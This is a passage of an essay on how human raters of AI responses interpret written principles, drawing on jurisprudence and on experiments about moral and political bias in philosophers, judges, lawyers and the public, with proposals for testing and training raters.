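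The disagreement affects how a developer should instruct raters. On Hart's view, a rater who decides a case the text doesn't settle is making policy, so a developer might prefer the rater to report "no answer". On Dworkin's view, the rater should work out which verdict best fits the text's purposes and the cases already decided. This is much harder for raters, who would need to know the developer's reasons. It also gives their own values more influence, because choosing the principle that best justifies past decisions is a moral judgement.

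### How rating differs

Raters use many of the same methods as ethicists and judges, but usually with less freedom and fewer obligations:

| | Ethicist | Judge | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing a vague principle | states a new, narrower norm | explains the reading in an opinion | usually leaves no record |
| Settled cases | may reject them | must follow binding ones | uses them if the developer supplies them |
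| Changing the principle | may do so | can't rewrite a statute, but some courts can overrule precedents | may not |
| Giving reasons | must, to persuade anyone | usually must | often records only a choice |
| Raising a new consideration | may do so at any time | may do so within the law | often has nowhere to record it |

Rating serves its purpose only if raters cannot change the principle. Suppose a rater decides, after reading 50 resignation requests, that the developer worries too much about paternalism. An ethicist who reached that conclusion would revise the principle and defend the new version. But if the rater acts on that conclusion, some ratings will follow the original principle and others the rater's version. A rater who could revise the principle could also make it agree with any prior opinion. The principle and the opinion would then never conflict, so no one could tell whether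 the written principle had any effect.

Judges accept a similar restriction. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who says the core of precedent is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. But a judge can follow a precedent and explain in the same opinion why it is wrong, so that a higher court or a legislature can change it. Similarly, a rater who thinks a principle gives a bad result could rate the case under the text as it stands and record the objection. The developer would then do the ethicist's work between rounds of rating, changing the principle when the objections are good. Raters see far more cases than the people who write principles, so without their objections the developer would miss much of the evidence that a principle needs revising.

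The lack of reasons is harder to defend, since a rater can explain a verdict without changing the principle. Reasons take time to write, and people may invent them after deciding, but the same is true of judges and ethicists. If raters record only the letter of the response they prefer, a developer can't tell who has interpreted the principle and who has revised it. For example, a rater who marks down repeated warnings as paternalistic is deciding what a vague word covers, as any rater must, while one who excuses paternalism towards users making a serious mistake has added an exception.

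The restriction on raters suits a principle like "don't warn about a risk the user has already mentioned", which a rater can apply without deciding whether it is wise. But Anthropic also wants Claude to act well in situations where a rule would have failed, and a rater who reads the text as literally as possible may penalise the good judgement that the text was meant to encourage. To rate such a response properly, the rater has to ask what a sensible person would have done, so the developer is again relying on the rater's own moral opinions.

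## Whether trained ethicists and judges escape their own prior opinions

If raters have to use moral judgement, a developer might look for people trained to set their own opinions aside, such as philosophers or judges. Researchers have tested both groups, usually by changing something that should make no difference, like the order of the cases or the defendant's politics, and checking whether the verdicts change.

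### Principles in the abstract and verdicts on cases

Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether people who value autonomy above everything else favour it whenever it conflicts with another principle. Her participants were 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. She counted truth-telling and confidentiality as separate principles alongside the four principles of medical ethics, making six. The students compared all 15 pairs, choosing the more important principle in each and rating the strength of their preference from 1 to 9.

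If a student's answers fit together perfectly, the answer for principles $i$ and $j$ is the ratio of their weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{w_i}{w_j}$$

Someone who values A twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, should value A six times as much as C. Real answers are less consistent, so Page used a standard method, the analytic hierarchy process, to turn each student's answers into six weights that add up to 1. Avoiding harm had the highest average weight (0.25), and the other five averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.16.

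The students also judged four medical cases, including a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses. The weights didn't predict their judgements. The 24 correlations between a principle's weight and the rating of a case ran from −0.17 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant.

Page's data are too weak to support the conclusion that people say they value the principles but don't use them directly to make decisions. With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant. The weights were also noisy. The students' inconsistency averaged 0.32, well above the recommended maximum of 0.10, on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is random answering. Two students could also value autonomy equally and still disagree about the transfusion, if one was thinking of the parents' right to decide and the other of the child's future choices.

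The result still gives developers reason to be wary of setting rubric weights by asking people how much they value care or restraint in general. It is safer to check which principle prevails when the two conflict in actual cases, as Buyl and colleagues did.

Professional training may not produce a stable ranking of principles either. Page describes an earlier study in which Israeli social workers agreed little on how to rank 12 ethical principles and changed their rankings from case to case. Their professional rankings didn't differ significantly from their personal ones.

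People may also choose a principle to suit a verdict they already prefer. In the first two of five studies in *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked students and members of the public whether it was permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a larger number. Liberals were more likely to endorse consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right, when the man had a stereotypically white name than when he had a stereotypically Black one. More conservative participants showed no such difference in this scenario.

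The man's name should not matter to a consequentialist. But a single answer would look like the application of a general principle, because the bias appears only when someone compares answers across the two names. A developer who asks raters to cite the principle behind each verdict could therefore miss this kind of bias completely.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Most experiments of this kind tested people without philosophical training, and some philosophers replied that the results don't apply to professionals. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the "expertise defense". According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), it works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to depend on irrelevant factors.

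For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave the same moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Two were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one (Schwitzgebel, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, 2012). In Push, someone can save the five only by pushing another person into the boxcar's path. Many people accept the first act and reject the second. The doctrine of the double effect offers a reason for this distinction, since it holds that causing a death can be permissible as a side effect of doing good, but not as the means.

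The order of the scenarios changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Reflective equilibrium allows people to revise a principle to fit their judgements about cases, but if those judgements depend on which case came first, the revised principle will also depend on it.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested the trolley problem again, along with a puzzle about a disease in which the same outcomes can be described as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were as susceptible to the order and wording of the cases as other academics were, even when the researchers made them wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The effects were no smaller among participants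 who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes people's verdict only on an act they would normally accept, and only when it comes straight after one they have rejected. If so, people would judge Switch more harshly after Push, but seeing Switch first would hardly change their verdict on Push. If the same happens in rating, someone who has just rejected a letter with five paragraphs of warnings may also reject a single sentence of warning that they would otherwise have accepted. Giving each rater the cases in a different random order would keep this from affecting every rating of a case in the same way.

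The philosophers in these experiments gave their own moral views, so the results don't show how well a philosopher would apply a principle that someone else had written, which is closer to what judges do.

### One protest with two causes

Before testing judges, Kahan and his collaborators studied ordinary people acting as jurors. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) showed participants a video of a political demonstration. The participants were about 200 members of the American public, according to Kahan's account for the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group on how values affect beliefs about facts. The researchers told them that the protesters were suing the police for breaking up the demonstration. The police said that the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them out of a building. The participants had to decide which side the video supported.

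All the participants watched the same video of a protest. Half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and half believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the ban on openly gay people in the US armed forces. Among people who favoured traditional social roles and duties to the community, 39% of those in the clinic group saw the protesters block pedestrians, compared with 74% in the recruitment centre group. Among people who favoured equality and individual choice, the figures were 76% in the clinic group and 45% in the recruitment centre group.

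Asking raters for facts instead of verdicts has limited benefit, because their opinions can also affect how they answer questions that sound factual. Raters have little room for opinion when asked whether a response mentions lost income. Whether the response puts pressure on the user also sounds like a factual question, but raters who dislike the advice may be quicker to see pressure in it.

### Judges, lawyers and the public

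Researchers have often studied judges by comparing their votes with their politics. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) criticise this method because people tend to settle or drop disputes when they can predict the result. If judges of all political views would agree on 9,999 disputes out of 10,000, and only the other one reached court, a study of court decisions would greatly exaggerate the influence of politics. A developer who studies only the cases on which raters disagreed would make the same mistake.

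The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 253 state judges, 800 members of the public, and more than 200 each of lawyers and law students. All of them ruled on two invented cases in which a statute was ambiguous:

- **Littering:** A law forbids leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. In one version they are aid workers who want to help people entering the country illegally, and in the other they are construction workers building a border fence.
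- **Disclosure:** A law makes it a crime for an official to "knowingly violate" a ban on releasing confidential information. A police officer told a family planning centre that a job applicant belonged to a group on the other side of the abortion debate, but he didn't know about the ban. The centre supports abortion rights in one version and opposes abortion in the other.

The participants then answered four questions about their values, such as whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. The researchers put these questions last to avoid prompting people to think politically about the cases.

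Changing the defendants might have some legal significance that the researchers overlooked, but that should move people of all outlooks in the same direction. Political bias should move opposed groups in opposite directions. Let $p$ be the share of a group that finds a violation, $H$ the group likely to oppose illegal immigration, and $E$ the group likely to sympathise with the migrants. A simple measure of bias in the littering case is

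$$B = \frac{(p_{H,\text{aid}} - p_{H,\text{fence}}) + (p_{E,\text{fence}} - p_{E,\text{aid}})}{2}$$

Among the public, 77% of group $H$ found a violation by the aid workers and 41% found one by the fence builders. In group $E$, the figures were 52% and 74%. The measure is therefore (36 + 22)/2, or 29 percentage points. Kahan and colleagues used a regression to estimate the same kind of effect for every group, with 95% margins of error:

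| Group | Littering | Disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

The judges were clearly less biased than the public. They were sharply divided over risks such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, along the same lines as everyone else, but they apparently kept their political opinions out of the two rulings. The lawyers did about as well, so this ability probably doesn't depend on experience as a judge. The law students' average fell between the public's and the judges', but the margin of error is too wide to distinguish them from either the public or a group with no bias.

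A small bias among the judges remains possible, because the margin of error extends up to 7 points. Kahan and colleagues calculate that the judges' results were 20 times as likely if the true effect was zero as if it was 10 points, and almost three times as likely as if it was 5 points. These ratios are this high partly by chance, because the estimate happened to fall 5 points below zero, further from any positive effect. An estimate of exactly zero with the same margin of error would have given ratios of about 4 and 1.4.

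The experiment separates the effect of legal training from that of prior opinion, but not from the effect of whatever led people into law. The researchers couldn't assign people to law school at random, and those who become lawyers may already be better at setting politics aside. The judges were volunteers, mostly recruited at conferences, and they ruled on only two invented cases.

### Opinions that judges share

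Most judges and lawyers held that the officer had broken the law even if he didn't know about the ban, and that the water containers weren't debris. The public split almost evenly over the officer. Kahan and colleagues say that neither dictionaries nor grammar settled the two cases, so something other than the text must have produced the agreement among judges and lawyers.

They explain this by "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term for a trained ability to recognise what kind of case one faces and which facts matter. They compare it to the way chess masters recognise a strong position and doctors recognise a likely disease. People acquire this ability through long experience and correct it by reviewing their successes and failures.

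This sort of shared habit could be a problem in a rater. Lawyers learn that ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, and they may have read that rule into a statute that left the question open. Lawmakers can expect courts to apply such conventions when they read statutes, but a developer can't expect raters to share conventions nobody has taught them, and any they do share may differ from what the developer intended.

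The measure of bias also can't detect an opinion that all the judges hold. Kahan and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in which bankruptcy judges decided whether to cancel a student's credit card debt. They were more willing to cancel it if she had spent the money visiting her mother, who had cancer, and buying her medicine than if she had spent it on a spring break trip. The judges' politics made no difference.

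Wistrich and colleagues took this as evidence that judges follow their feelings. Kahan and colleagues reply that the reason for the spending was legally relevant, because the only issue was whether the student had meant to defraud the lender. Both explanations fit the result, and comparing liberal with conservative judges doesn't show which is right. A developer has the same difficulty when all ten raters prefer the letter with warnings.

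Judges may also rely more on their opinions when the law itself calls for a value judgement. In a 1999 study by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues also describe, judges and law students considered research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' opinions predicted whether they would treat the research as decisive when ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional, but not whether they would admit it as evidence. The students' opinions predicted both.

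Kahan and colleagues don't count the ruling on constitutionality as biased, because that question legitimately involves a judge's values. This makes the good result on the littering statute less reassuring for rating AI, because deciding whether a paragraph of warnings is "paternalistic" is probably more like deciding whether a punishment is constitutional than whether a water container is debris.

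### What might carry over to raters

None of these experiments used AI models as judges or had people rate AI responses, so it is untested whether legal training or anything like it would help a rater. But the results suggest which kinds of training are worth trying.

Hiring people who reason well is probably not enough to keep prior opinions out of the ratings. Kahan and colleagues cite several studies in which the members of the public who were best at careful analytical thinking were also the most divided over issues such as climate change and gun control. These studies and the philosophers' results give little support for choosing raters for their intelligence or telling them to take more time. Anthropic's early practice of keeping crowdworkers who wrote sophisticated conversations may have improved the ratings in other ways, but there is no reason to think it made the workers more neutral.

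Practice on the task itself looks more promising. Lawyers spend years applying texts they didn't write and see courts accept or reject their readings. Most raters have had no comparable practice, especially if they record a preference and never learn whether it matched the reference reading. A developer could give them settled cases to practise on, including conflict cases, and explain each mistake. Nobody knows how much practice this would take, but the law students had all completed at least a semester and still showed some signs of bias.

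Hiring lawyers as raters wouldn't necessarily work either, because the judges and lawyers resisted their political opinions only on legal questions. A lawyer comparing two resignation letters isn't interpreting a statute and may judge them much as anyone else would. Doctors who rate medical advice know more about the risks than other raters do, but their training may also have given them firm views on how much to warn patients.

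The 2016 experiment measured only how people ruled, so it gives no evidence on whether writing reasons or facing an appeal helps. Reasons still matter for public trust. Kahan and colleagues argue that people without legal training will see bias even in impartial rulings when a case is politically divisive, and that judges haven't learned how to convince them otherwise. A developer could have the same trouble defending accurate ratings to users who dislike the result.

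A developer could test raters with a similar design. It would recruit raters with opposed views on climate policy and give them the same principle and the same two resignation letters, changing only whether the user is leaving an oil company or an environmental campaign group. If raters on each side preferred more warnings when the user was leaving the employer they approved of, their politics would be affecting the ratings. Unlike Kahan and colleagues, the developer could also choose at random which raters to train, and so find out whether the training made the difference.
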